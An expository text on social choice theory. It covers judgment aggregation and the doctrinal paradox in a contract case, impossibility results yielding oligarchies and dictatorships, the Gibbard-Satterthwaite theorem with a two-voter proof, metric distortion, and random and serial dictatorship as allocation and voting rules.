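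Questions are affine if the only restrictions on the answers concern whether the number of yeses is odd or even. Suppose a court must decide whether one signature is genuine, whether another is genuine, and whether the two are alike, meaning both genuine or both forged. The answers are consistent if one or three of them are yes. Three judges can avoid both contradiction and dictatorship by answering yes to a question when an odd number of them do. But under this rule, a judge who changes her vote from no to yes can change the court's answer from yes to no. In *Abstract Arrowian Aggregation*, Nehring and Puppe (2010) exclude such rules by requiring monotonicity. They prove that total blockedness alone then makes dictatorship unavoidable.

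Some questions are connected loosely enough that majority rule gives consistent answers. In an example from Szegedy and Xu, a jury votes on whether a suspect had a knife and whether he was the murderer, and everyone agrees that he can't have been the murderer without a knife. The jury could contradict itself only if one majority voted for "murderer" and another for "no knife". Any two majorities share at least one juror, and that juror would have contradicted herself. In the contract case, a contradiction requires three majorities, for "contract", "breach" and "not liable", which may have no judge in common.

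The same subject can lead to a dictator under one set of questions and not under another. In Nehring and Puppe's example, people submit rankings that may contain ties. We ask whether each set of options is a "lower set", meaning that it contains some option and everything ranked no higher, instead of asking whether x is at least as good as y. For any two lower sets of a ranking, one contains the other. Any contradiction therefore involves just two sets, neither of which contains the other, so majority rule is consistent. For the council's rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, the only lower set with a majority is the whole set of options, so all three tie.

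Nehring and Puppe leave readers to judge whether this method solves Arrow's problem. It has a serious drawback. If three people rank four options CDAB, DABC and CABD, the method puts C first and ties A, B and D, although everyone prefers A to B.

### Leaving questions open

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors objected in 2006 that these results depend on requiring the group to answer every question, which he considered unnatural. He dropped this requirement and found that the remaining rules were weak oligarchies, which may accept more than their members agree on. His proof needed an infinite and logically rich set of propositions.

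Dietrich and List proved a stronger result for finite sets. They require only that the group accept whatever follows from the propositions it already accepts, a condition called deductive closure. If the group also respects unanimity and treats all propositions alike, including negations, the only possible aggregation rules are strong oligarchies.

This result requires that at least three of the propositions form a contradiction that disappears if any one is removed. It must also be possible to make such a contradiction consistent by negating an even number of its members. The contract case meets both conditions, since "contract", "breach" and "not liable" become consistent if we negate the first two. If the group may use different methods for different propositions, the theorem also requires the chains of inference described above.

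| What the court requires, besides unanimity and independence | Rules that remain in the contract case |
|---|---|
| A consistent answer to every question | Oligarchies that answer no when members disagree |
| A consistent answer to every question, treating yes and no alike | Dictatorships |
| Deductive closure, treating yes and no alike | Oligarchies that leave disputed questions open |

With the votes in the example, the oligarchy of judges 1 and 2 now finds that there was a contract and leaves the other two questions open. The intersection rule leaves all three questions open.

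Requiring a large majority avoids contradictions without an oligarchy, but it violates deductive closure. Suppose a court of ten needs seven votes for either answer to a question. "Contract", "breach" and "not liable" can't all get seven votes, because that would take 21 votes, and ten judges who each consistently support at most two of the three can cast only 20. But if seven judges find a contract, seven find a breach and only four find both, the court accepts both premises without accepting that the defendant is liable, which follows from them. Four judges vote for liability and six against, so the court gives no ruling on it.

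Judges are seldom certain. In *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs*, Wang and Kim (2023) study how a group can turn its members' probabilities into yes-or-no beliefs. The group must accept any proposition that everyone is certain is true, and must not accept any that everyone is certain is false. Its belief in a proposition may depend only on the probabilities that members give that proposition, and it must accept whatever follows from its beliefs. With at least three people and a suitably connected set of propositions, the only possible rules are oligarchies, in which the group accepts a proposition when every oligarch gives it a probability of 1.

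A threshold below certainty causes problems even with one judge. If she is 95 percent sure of the contract and, independently, 95 percent sure of the breach, she is only about 90 percent sure of both. With a threshold of 95 percent, she would accept both premises but not liability. If the group must also give a consistent answer to every question, no rule meets these requirements for some sets of questions, not even a dictatorship. Since courts can't wait for certainty, these results are a good reason to stop deciding each proposition separately.

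Nagai and Ono (2026), in *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, extend the problem to judgments about what must or may be true. They show that dictatorship is unavoidable even for some sets of statements built from a single proposition p by repeating the word "necessarily". The meaning of such a statement depends on which situations count as possible from which others. In one simple case, four situations form a circle, and the statements reduce to four claims, each that p is true in two neighbouring situations. Anyone who accepts the claim about situations 1 and 2 and the claim about situations 3 and 4 must accept the other two.

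The theorem assumes unanimity and equal treatment of claims and their denials. Equal treatment is essential in the four-situation case. Without it, an oligarchy could reject every claim on which its members disagreed and never contradict itself. This is because it would accept exactly the claims that hold if p is true only in the situations where all the oligarchs think it is.

### Tolerating a few contradictions

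A court might tolerate an occasional contradiction if that let it use a better rule. Suppose each judge independently holds one of the four permitted views, all equally likely. Let ε be the probability that the court's answers contradict the law, and let the distance between two rules be the share of profiles for which their answers differ.

Nehama proves that if n judges decide each of the three questions separately, their rule is within a distance of

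10(n²ε)^(1/5)

of one that is always consistent. With m premises instead of two, the bound is 5m(n²ε)^(1/(m² + m − 1)). The consistent rules are the oligarchies and the trivial rules described earlier.

This bound is too weak to be of much use to a real court. With 100 judges, ε must be below 10⁻¹⁴ for the bound to guarantee even 90 percent agreement with a consistent rule. With fewer than twelve judges, a contradiction in just one of the 4ⁿ profiles makes the bound exceed 1, so it restricts nothing. Filmus and colleagues report that Nehama later improved the bound to a constant times (nε)^(1/3) for a court that uses one rule throughout.

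Filmus and colleagues removed the dependence on the number of judges. They show that for every δ > 0 there is an ε > 0, the same for courts of every size, such that if f(x ∧ y) = f(x) ∧ f(y) with probability at least 1 − ε, then f differs from an oligarchy or a constant rule on at most a share δ of vote patterns. However, ε shrinks exponentially as δ shrinks, and they leave open the best possible relation between the two.

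The constant rules are an exception. If each judge on a large court independently accepts each premise with probability 0.9, about 81 percent of them vote for liability. A majority then votes yes on all three questions almost every time, so majority rule is almost always consistent. This fits the theorem, which Filmus and colleagues extend to such probabilities, because a rule whose outcome is nearly always yes is close to a constant rule. The theorem is therefore a problem mainly for courts whose decisions are hard to predict.

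On a large court that is evenly divided on both premises, majority rule satisfies the equation only about 75 percent of the time. Chase and colleagues find that a rule can spread influence widely and reach about 81.5 percent, but no more. Above that level, either the rule favours one answer, or knowing whether an odd or even number of members in some small group voted yes helps to predict the outcome.

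*Approximate Polymorphisms of Predicates* (Alekseev and Filmus, 2025) extends the approximate theorem to every consistency condition on a fixed number of yes-or-no questions. It shows that any set of rules that is nearly always consistent is close to a set that is always consistent, though the latter may use different rules for different questions. The general proof gives a far weaker bound, in which the permitted ε shrinks like the reciprocal of a tower of exponentials.

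One of their examples shows why this last qualification matters. Suppose the court's third question is whether the defendant is not liable, so the answer should be no exactly when there was a contract and a breach. If the court must use one rule throughout, only dictatorships are always consistent. But suppose judges 1 and 2 decide everything. When at most 60 percent of the whole court votes yes, the answer is yes only if both of them vote yes. When more than 60 percent votes yes, a yes from either of them is enough.

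On a large, evenly divided court, about half the judges vote yes on each premise and three quarters vote to clear the defendant. Support for each premise therefore almost always falls below 60 percent, while support for clearing the defendant exceeds it. Judges 1 and 2 must agree to find a contract or a breach, but either of them can clear the defendant. The rule is then a two-judge oligarchy with a different default for the last question, and its rulings are nearly always consistent.

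### Deciding by premises or by conclusion

The most common reply to these theorems is that the court shouldn't vote on all three questions separately. It could vote only on the premises and derive the verdict from the results, or vote only on the verdict. In the example, the defendant is liable under the first procedure but not the second. Chase and colleagues describe these as two natural ways of combining the same opinions and ask which rules give the same verdict under both. In the contract case, this requires f(x ∧ y) = f(x) ∧ f(y), so the oligarchies are the only non-constant rules under which the choice of procedure never affects the verdict.

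Both procedures violate independence, at least if the court has to state a view on all three questions. Nehama defends independence because it is simple and is useful when a group decides its questions at different times or doesn't yet know which it will face. He cites Bruce Chapman and Philippe Mongin, who object that independence requires the group to ignore its members' reasons. The objection is strong in this case because the judges agree that liability depends on the two premises, and a procedure that counts votes on liability separately from votes on the premises ignores that agreement.

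Deciding by conclusion respects the majority's view of the verdict but leaves the court without reasons for it. In the example, the court couldn't explain its decision by saying that there was no contract or no breach, because a majority of its judges reject each explanation. A later court, or a company drafting its next contract, would learn little from the ruling.

Deciding by premises gives the court reasons, but it can produce a verdict that most or even all of the judges reject. Suppose the claimant must also prove that she suffered a loss, and each of the three judges rejects a different one of the three premises. Every judge then thinks the defendant is not liable, but each premise has two votes out of three, so the court finds the defendant liable.

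The choice also affects which mistakes the court makes. Suppose each of three judges is right about each premise 60 percent of the time, with independent errors. If there was both a contract and a breach, the court correctly finds the defendant liable 42 percent of the time when it votes on the premises and 30 percent when it votes on the conclusion. If there was neither, it wrongly finds the defendant liable 12 percent of the time by premises and 7 percent by conclusion. Deciding by conclusion therefore favours the defendant in both cases.

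The court also has to decide which questions are the premises. The law settles this in the contract case, but Nehama points out that some sets of questions allow more than one choice. Suppose the judges split over the two signatures as they did over the contract and the breach. Two of the three think the first signature is genuine, two think the second is, and only judge 1 thinks the signatures are alike, meaning both genuine or both forged. If the court votes on each signature, it finds both genuine. If it votes on the first signature and on whether the two are alike, it finds the first genuine and the second forged. Whoever chooses the premises can therefore decide whether the second signature counts as genuine, much as the person who set the council's agenda could decide what the town did.

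A judge can exploit the premise-based procedure too. In the contract case, judge 2 believes there was a contract but no breach, and she sees that the court is about to hold the defendant liable. If she also votes that there was no contract, only judge 1 still votes that there was one, and the court finds the defendant not liable, as she thinks it should. Nehama cites a proof by Dietrich and List that every rule that violates independence gives someone an opportunity to change an answer she disagrees with by misreporting her views. If the court instead takes a majority vote on the verdict alone, judge 2 gains nothing by misreporting, because a vote for liability could only help the side she opposes.

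## Electing a winner when voters may misreport: dictatorship and lotteries

Judge 2 could change the court's verdict by voting against her own view of the contract. Voters electing a single winner can also gain by misreporting their preferences. Under plurality voting, the option with the most first-place votes wins. Suppose three voters rank three options ABC, BCA and CBA, and alphabetical order breaks ties. If everyone votes honestly, each option gets one vote and the tie-break elects A, voter 3's last choice. If voter 3 ranks B first instead, B wins by two votes to one, which she prefers. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, by Conitzer and Walsh, opens with a similar example. As we saw, voters can also gain by misreporting under Borda's rule.

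A voting rule is strategyproof if no voter, in any profile, can get a winner she prefers by misreporting her ranking. A dictatorship here means a rule that elects whatever one fixed voter ranks first. It is strategyproof because the dictator gets her favourite by voting honestly and nobody else's ballot has any effect.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

The philosopher Michael Dummett and the mathematician Robin Farquharson conjectured in 1961 that voting systems can't prevent strategic voting. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved a version of this for rules that always elect exactly one option, accept every profile of rankings and don't use chance. If at least three options can win under such a rule and the rule is strategyproof, it is a dictatorship. The economist Mark Satterthwaite proved the same theorem independently in 1975.

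With only two options, as in a vote on the court's verdict alone, majority rule is strategyproof. With three or more, an oligarchy does not stop voters from gaining by misreporting. An election has to produce a winner, so the oligarchs need a default for when they disagree. Suppose voters 1 and 2 elect an option if both rank it first, and otherwise C wins. If their true rankings are ABC and BAC, C wins although both rank it last, and either could do better by ranking the other's favourite first.

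The theorem also depends on voters being free to submit any ranking. If preferences are single-peaked, a group with an odd number of voters can elect the median voter's favourite, and nobody gains by lying. If the result is "warm", Papa Bear, who likes his porridge hot, can't change it to "hot". He can only change it to "cold", by claiming to want cold porridge. But Conitzer and Walsh point out that a group can't make preferences single-peaked when they aren't. If it rejected ballots that weren't single-peaked, it would force some voters to misreport.

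### A proof for two voters

In *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*, Demuynck (2026) presents a proof by the economist Arunava Sen that starts with two voters. It is short with three options and no ties in the rankings. It assumes that the rule is strategyproof and that an option wins if both voters rank it first.

The first step is to show that the winner is always the first choice of one of the two voters. Suppose voter 1 ranks A first, voter 2 ranks B first, and C wins. Voter 1 must prefer C to B, since otherwise she could make B win by ranking it first too. For the same reason, voter 2 must prefer C to A. Both voters therefore rank C second.

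| Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Winner | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACB | BCA | C | By assumption |
| ABC | BCA | B | If C won, voter 1 could rank B first and get B. If A won, voter 1 in the row above would submit this ballot to get A. |
| ACB | BAC | A | The same argument with the voters' roles reversed |
| ABC | BAC | Both A and B | Voter 1 could get A by submitting ACB, and voter 2 could get B by submitting BCA. |

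The last row is a contradiction, so C can't win in the first row. A rule that elects compromise candidates gives each voter a reason to pretend she dislikes them.

The second step is to show that the same voter always prevails. Suppose A wins in some profile where voter 1 ranks A first and voter 2 ranks B first. Then A wins in every such profile. If voter 1 reordered her lower choices and A lost, she would do better to submit her old ballot. If voter 2 reordered her lower choices and B won, she would have done better to submit the new ballot in the original profile.

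If voter 2 ranks C first instead, A must still win, because if C won, a voter 2 whose true ranking was BCA could submit this ballot to get C instead of A. Next, suppose voter 1 ranks C first and voter 2 ranks B first. C must win, because if B won, a voter 1 whose true ranking was CAB could rank A first and get A instead. Repeating these two steps covers every pair of different favourites, and voter 1's favourite wins each time, so she is the dictator.

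With two voters and three options, there are 36 possible preference profiles and 3³⁶ (about 150 quadrillion) possible voting rules. The two dictatorships are the only rules that are both strategyproof and certain to elect an option that both voters rank first.

For larger groups, Demuynck treats voters 1 and 2 as a pair who submit identical ballots. The resulting rule has one fewer voter, so it has a dictator if the theorem holds for smaller groups. If the dictator is someone outside the pair, she still dictates when voters 1 and 2 disagree. If the pair dictates, one of its members does so when they disagree. It is always the same member, because if a third voter's ballot determined which one, that voter could profit by misreporting. Ninjbat (2018), in *A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem*, proves the theorem by shrinking a powerful group until one person is left, as the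 textbook proof of Arrow's theorem does.

### Is strategic voting so bad?

The theorem would be a strong argument for dictatorship if strategic voting were always harmful. Conitzer and Walsh give several reasons to worry about strategic voting. A popular option can lose because voters wrongly believe it has no chance and abandon it, and the result then doesn't show how popular it was. Voters with better information cast more effective ballots. People also spend effort working out how to vote, and everyone would be better off if nobody did.

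Misreporting also sometimes improves the result. In the opening example, one majority prefers B to A and another prefers B to C, but B wins only because voter 3 misreports. Conitzer and Walsh also discuss rules that make a successful misreport hard to find. Finding one can take an impractical amount of computation under the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, but is easy under plurality and Borda's rule.

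### What a dictator can cost

A dictatorship prevents misreporting by ignoring nearly all the ballots, and this can lead to very bad decisions. One way to measure the loss is to imagine people and options as points in a space, where each person prefers options closer to her. A rule's metric distortion is the highest possible ratio between the total distance from people to the option it elects and the lowest total distance for any option.

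Suppose n people have to choose a meeting place, either x or y, which are two kilometres apart. The dictator lives halfway between x and y, and the other n − 1 people live at y. If she picks x, she travels one kilometre and the others travel two each, for a total of 2(n − 1) + 1 = 2n − 1 kilometres. If they met at y, the total would be one kilometre. The total distance is therefore 5 times as large at x as at y with three people, and 201 times as large with 101.

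No dictatorship can do worse than 2n − 1 times the smallest possible total distance. Let y be the option with the smallest total, and let d be the dictator's distance from y. The dictator picks an option x that is no further from her than y, so x and y are at most 2d apart, and each of the other n − 1 people travels at most 2d further to x than to y. Choosing x therefore adds at most 2(n − 1)d to the smallest total. That total is at least d, because it includes the dictator's distance to y, so the ratio is at most 1 + 2(n − 1) = 2n − 1.

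Kanellopoulos and Voudouris (2026), in *Truthful Two-Facility Location with Candidate Locations in Metric Spaces*, prove that no strategyproof rule without chance can guarantee a lower ratio if the people and options may form any metric space. They place three options so that every ranking is possible, which by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem means that someone is a dictator. They then put her almost midway between two of the options and everyone else at the one she likes less. (Their paper is about placing two facilities, but this proof needs only one.)

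If voters and candidates all lie on a line, strategyproof rules can do much better. Feldman, Fiat and Golomb (2015), in *On Voting and Facility Location*, show that the median rule keeps the ratio at or below 3, the best possible for a deterministic strategyproof rule. A lottery that favours voters near the middle lowers this bound to 2.

The ratio also depends on adding up different people's costs, which Arrow would have considered meaningless. If we instead compare the longest journeys, the dictator in the example only doubles the distance, from one kilometre to two. *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Games with Candidate Locations* (2020) shows that the longest journey under a dictatorship is never more than three times as long as under the best option, however many people there are.

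### Drawing the dictator by lot

Under random dictatorship, everyone submits a ballot, someone draws one at random, and the option ranked first on it wins. The rule is still strategyproof, because a voter's ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then she wants her true favourite at the top.

In the meeting-place example, the lottery picks the person in the middle with probability 1/n, which gives a total of 2n − 1 kilometres. Otherwise the total is one kilometre. The expected total is therefore (2n − 1 + n − 1)/n = 3 − 2/n kilometres. Anshelevich and Postl (2015), in *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences*, prove that the expected ratio never exceeds 3 − 2/n. This bound follows from the argument about a fixed dictator. If the lottery picks person k, the total exceeds the minimum by at most 2(n − 1) times k's distance from the best option. The average of these distances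 is the minimum total divided by n, so the expected excess is at most 2(n − 1)/n times the minimum.

Other rules do better if voters are honest. With two options and two voters who disagree, a rule without chance must elect one voter's favourite. If that voter is almost midway between the options and the other voter is at the losing option, the ratio is close to 3. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers eventually found rules that guarantee a ratio of at most 3 for any number of voters. One of them, Plurality Veto, starts by giving each option one point for each voter who ranks it first. Voters then take turns subtracting a point from the option they like least among those with points left.

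| Rule, for any metric space | Highest ratio to the minimum total | Strategyproof? |
|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship | 2n − 1 | Yes |
| Plurality Veto | 3 | No |
| Random dictatorship | 3 − 2/n, on average | Yes |
| Best known lottery (Cai and colleagues) | At most 2.1248, on average | No |

No rule, even one that uses chance, can guarantee less than about 2.1126, so the lottery Cai and colleagues propose is very close to the best possible.

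In the meeting-place example with 101 people, random dictatorship has an expected ratio of 2.98, but there is about a 1 percent chance that the total will be 201 times the minimum. The worst cases require voters who are nearly indifferent between their top two options. When a committee elects one of its own members and everyone's favourite is herself, Anshelevich and Postl's bound for random dictatorship falls to 2 − 2/n. A fixed dictator can still produce a ratio of n − 1 in that setting, if she is at x and everyone else is at y.

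### Why the lottery has to pick a person

In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) worked out which rules are strategyproof when chance is allowed. Voters submit rankings without ties, and the rule gives each option a probability of winning. The rule is strategyproof if no voter can raise her expected utility by misreporting, whatever utilities are consistent with her true ranking.

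He proved that every such rule is a lottery over two kinds of simpler rule. Under a unilateral rule, only one voter's ballot has any effect. Under a duple rule, only two particular options can win. For example, a lottery over duple rules can draw two options from a hat and let the majority choose between them. This is strategyproof because a voter's ranking of any two options matters only if that pair is drawn. But everyone may dislike both of the options drawn.

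Gibbard credits the economist Hugo Sonnenschein with a corollary that excludes such cases. Suppose there are at least three options, and the rule never elects an option if everyone prefers another option to it. No duple rule can then be part of the lottery, because everyone might prefer a third option to both of its possible winners. The rule must therefore be a lottery over dictatorships. If it is also anonymous, every voter must have the same chance of being the dictator.

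This limits how well an honest vote can work. Suppose ten colleagues are choosing a restaurant. Each has a different favourite, and all of them rank restaurant c second. Under random dictatorship c never wins, because nobody ranks it first, although nine of the ten prefer it to whichever restaurant wins. *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) uses a similar profile to show that a good rule sometimes has to elect an option that is nobody's favourite. Suppose c is at the hub of a wheel, the favourites are at the ends of its spokes, and each colleague is halfway along the spoke to her own favourite. If everyone travels along the spokes, the group's total distance to any of the favourites is 2.8 times its total distance to c.

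All ten colleagues may even prefer c to the lottery. If each values her favourite at 1, c at 0.6 and the rest at 0, the lottery is worth only 0.1 to each of them. Gibbard shows that any lottery over two or more dictators can be worse for every voter than some alternative. With three or more options, the only strategyproof rules that never produce a lottery everyone would exchange for another are dictatorships with a fixed dictator.

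A different kind of lottery, the maximal lottery, would choose c. Its probabilities are set so that no other lottery has an expected majority against it (Brandt, 2017, *Rolling the Dice*). Since c beats every other restaurant by nine votes to one, it wins for certain. In the council's profile of ABC, BCA and CAB, where no option beats both of the others, each wins with probability 1/3. The lottery of Cai and colleagues refines this idea. Gibbard's theorem implies that neither rule is strategyproof, so a group has to choose between finding compromises like c and removing every incentive to lie.

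Gibbard himself thought that all lotteries over unilateral and duple rules were "grossly defective as a way of making community decisions". Conitzer and Walsh say, more mildly, that random dictatorship is perhaps not entirely unreasonable. How bad random dictatorship is depends largely on what the group is deciding.

### Choosing rooms in turn

When students choose rooms in a shared house one after another, they are using a serial dictatorship. The first student takes her favourite room, the second takes her favourite of those left, and so on. The rule is strategyproof because a student's place in the order doesn't depend on what she says, and she can do no better than take the best remaining room. If nobody is indifferent between two rooms, it is also impossible to reallocate the rooms afterwards in a way that helps one student without hurting another. The first student already has her favourite,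 so moving her would make her worse off. With her room fixed, the same is true of the second student, and then of everyone after her.

The first student is a dictator in Arrow's sense. She cares only about her own room, so she is indifferent among the allocations that give her the room she wants, and the other students decide among those. Gibbard describes the general version, in which a "prime henchman" chooses among the options that the dictator likes equally well.

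People accept this arrangement because each choice mostly concerns the person who makes it. A student who picks a room takes away only one of the others' options, whereas a dictator who picks the restaurant decides where everyone eats. Suppose ten students rank ten rooms independently and at random, then choose in turn. The first gets her favourite, the fifth has a 60 percent chance of getting hers, and the last has a 10 percent chance. If 1 is a student's favourite room and 10 her least favourite, the average rank of the rooms students get is about 2.2, compared with 5.5 under random assignment.

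If all ten students rank the rooms in the same order, however, the tenth gets the worst room only because she chooses last. The order then needs a justification, and the obvious one is that it was drawn by lottery. Brandt calls the resulting rule random serial dictatorship and notes that versions of random dictatorship are used to assign objects fairly. If a university instead lets students choose in order of age or grades, those at the end can reasonably ask why that should determine who gets the quiet room.

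The same method works for assigning school places, with several places at each school, though the choices are less private. Parents care who else attends a school, and a child who lives next door may have a stronger claim to a place than a child across town.

Drawing the order by lot can be inefficient. Suppose two students rank four rooms ABCD and the other two rank them BACD. Each of the first two gets A with probability 5/12 and B with probability 1/12. For the other two, the probabilities are reversed. All four would be better off if each exchanged her 1/12 chance of her second choice for an extra 1/12 chance of her first. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that when people may be indifferent between options, no version of random dictatorship is both efficient and strategyproof.

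*A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (Peters, 2023) shows that serial dictatorship and the more democratic Plurality Veto are instances of one more general rule. In both, people take turns acting on what those before them have left.

### Does a lottery treat people equally?

Unlike fixed dictatorships and proper oligarchies, random dictatorship is anonymous, because swapping two voters' ballots never changes any option's chance of winning. Before the draw, all voters' opinions count equally. Brandt says it "enjoys a high degree of fairness". A lottery also lets two people who disagree pick one winner without favouring either person or either option. Ancient Athens chose officials by lot, which people there widely saw as a mark of democracy.

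A lottery also helps permanent minorities. With a new draw for each decision, agent 3 decides the outcome a third of the time on average, even if agents 1 and 2 always vote alike.

One objection to random dictatorship is that only the drawn agent's ballot decides the outcome, and the rest are ignored. Giving every agent an equal chance of being drawn doesn't make the ignored ballots matter more. In a yes-or-no vote among three agents, random dictatorship gives each an influence of 1/3, compared with 1/2 under majority rule. With 101 agents, the figures are about 1 percent and 8 percent.

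The winner may also face strong opposition. If two of three people want A and the third wants B, random dictatorship elects B a third of the time. Brandt calculates that each person is satisfied with probability 5/9 on average, compared with 2/3 under majority rule. He warns that the majority may resist such a result, but thinks that giving the minority a chance can be very desirable in some settings.

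Equal treatment alone isn't enough to justify a voting rule, since a group that ignored all the ballots and drew an option from a hat would also treat its members equally. Random dictatorship also gives popular options a better chance than unpopular ones, and gives nobody a reason to lie. Choosing the dictator at random answers the complaint that a dictatorship favours a particular person, but not the complaint that it makes too little use of what everyone else wants.

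The second complaint is weak when the students choose rooms, because each student's wishes about her own room affect which one she gets. It is also weak when two people want the same indivisible thing and no compromise exists. It is strong in the case of the ten colleagues, who could all have had their second choice.

How often the group draws lots also matters. If a country drew one citizen's name and let her rule for life, everyone would have had the same chance, but one person would hold all the power for decades. A new draw for each decision spreads power over time. Sometimes a group can avoid the gamble by dividing what it is deciding about. Brandt notes that the probabilities can stand for shares of time or money instead. If 60 percent of a radio station's listeners put jazz first and 40 percent put folk first, the station can give jazz 60 percent of its airtime and folk the rest, so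 neither group risks getting nothing.
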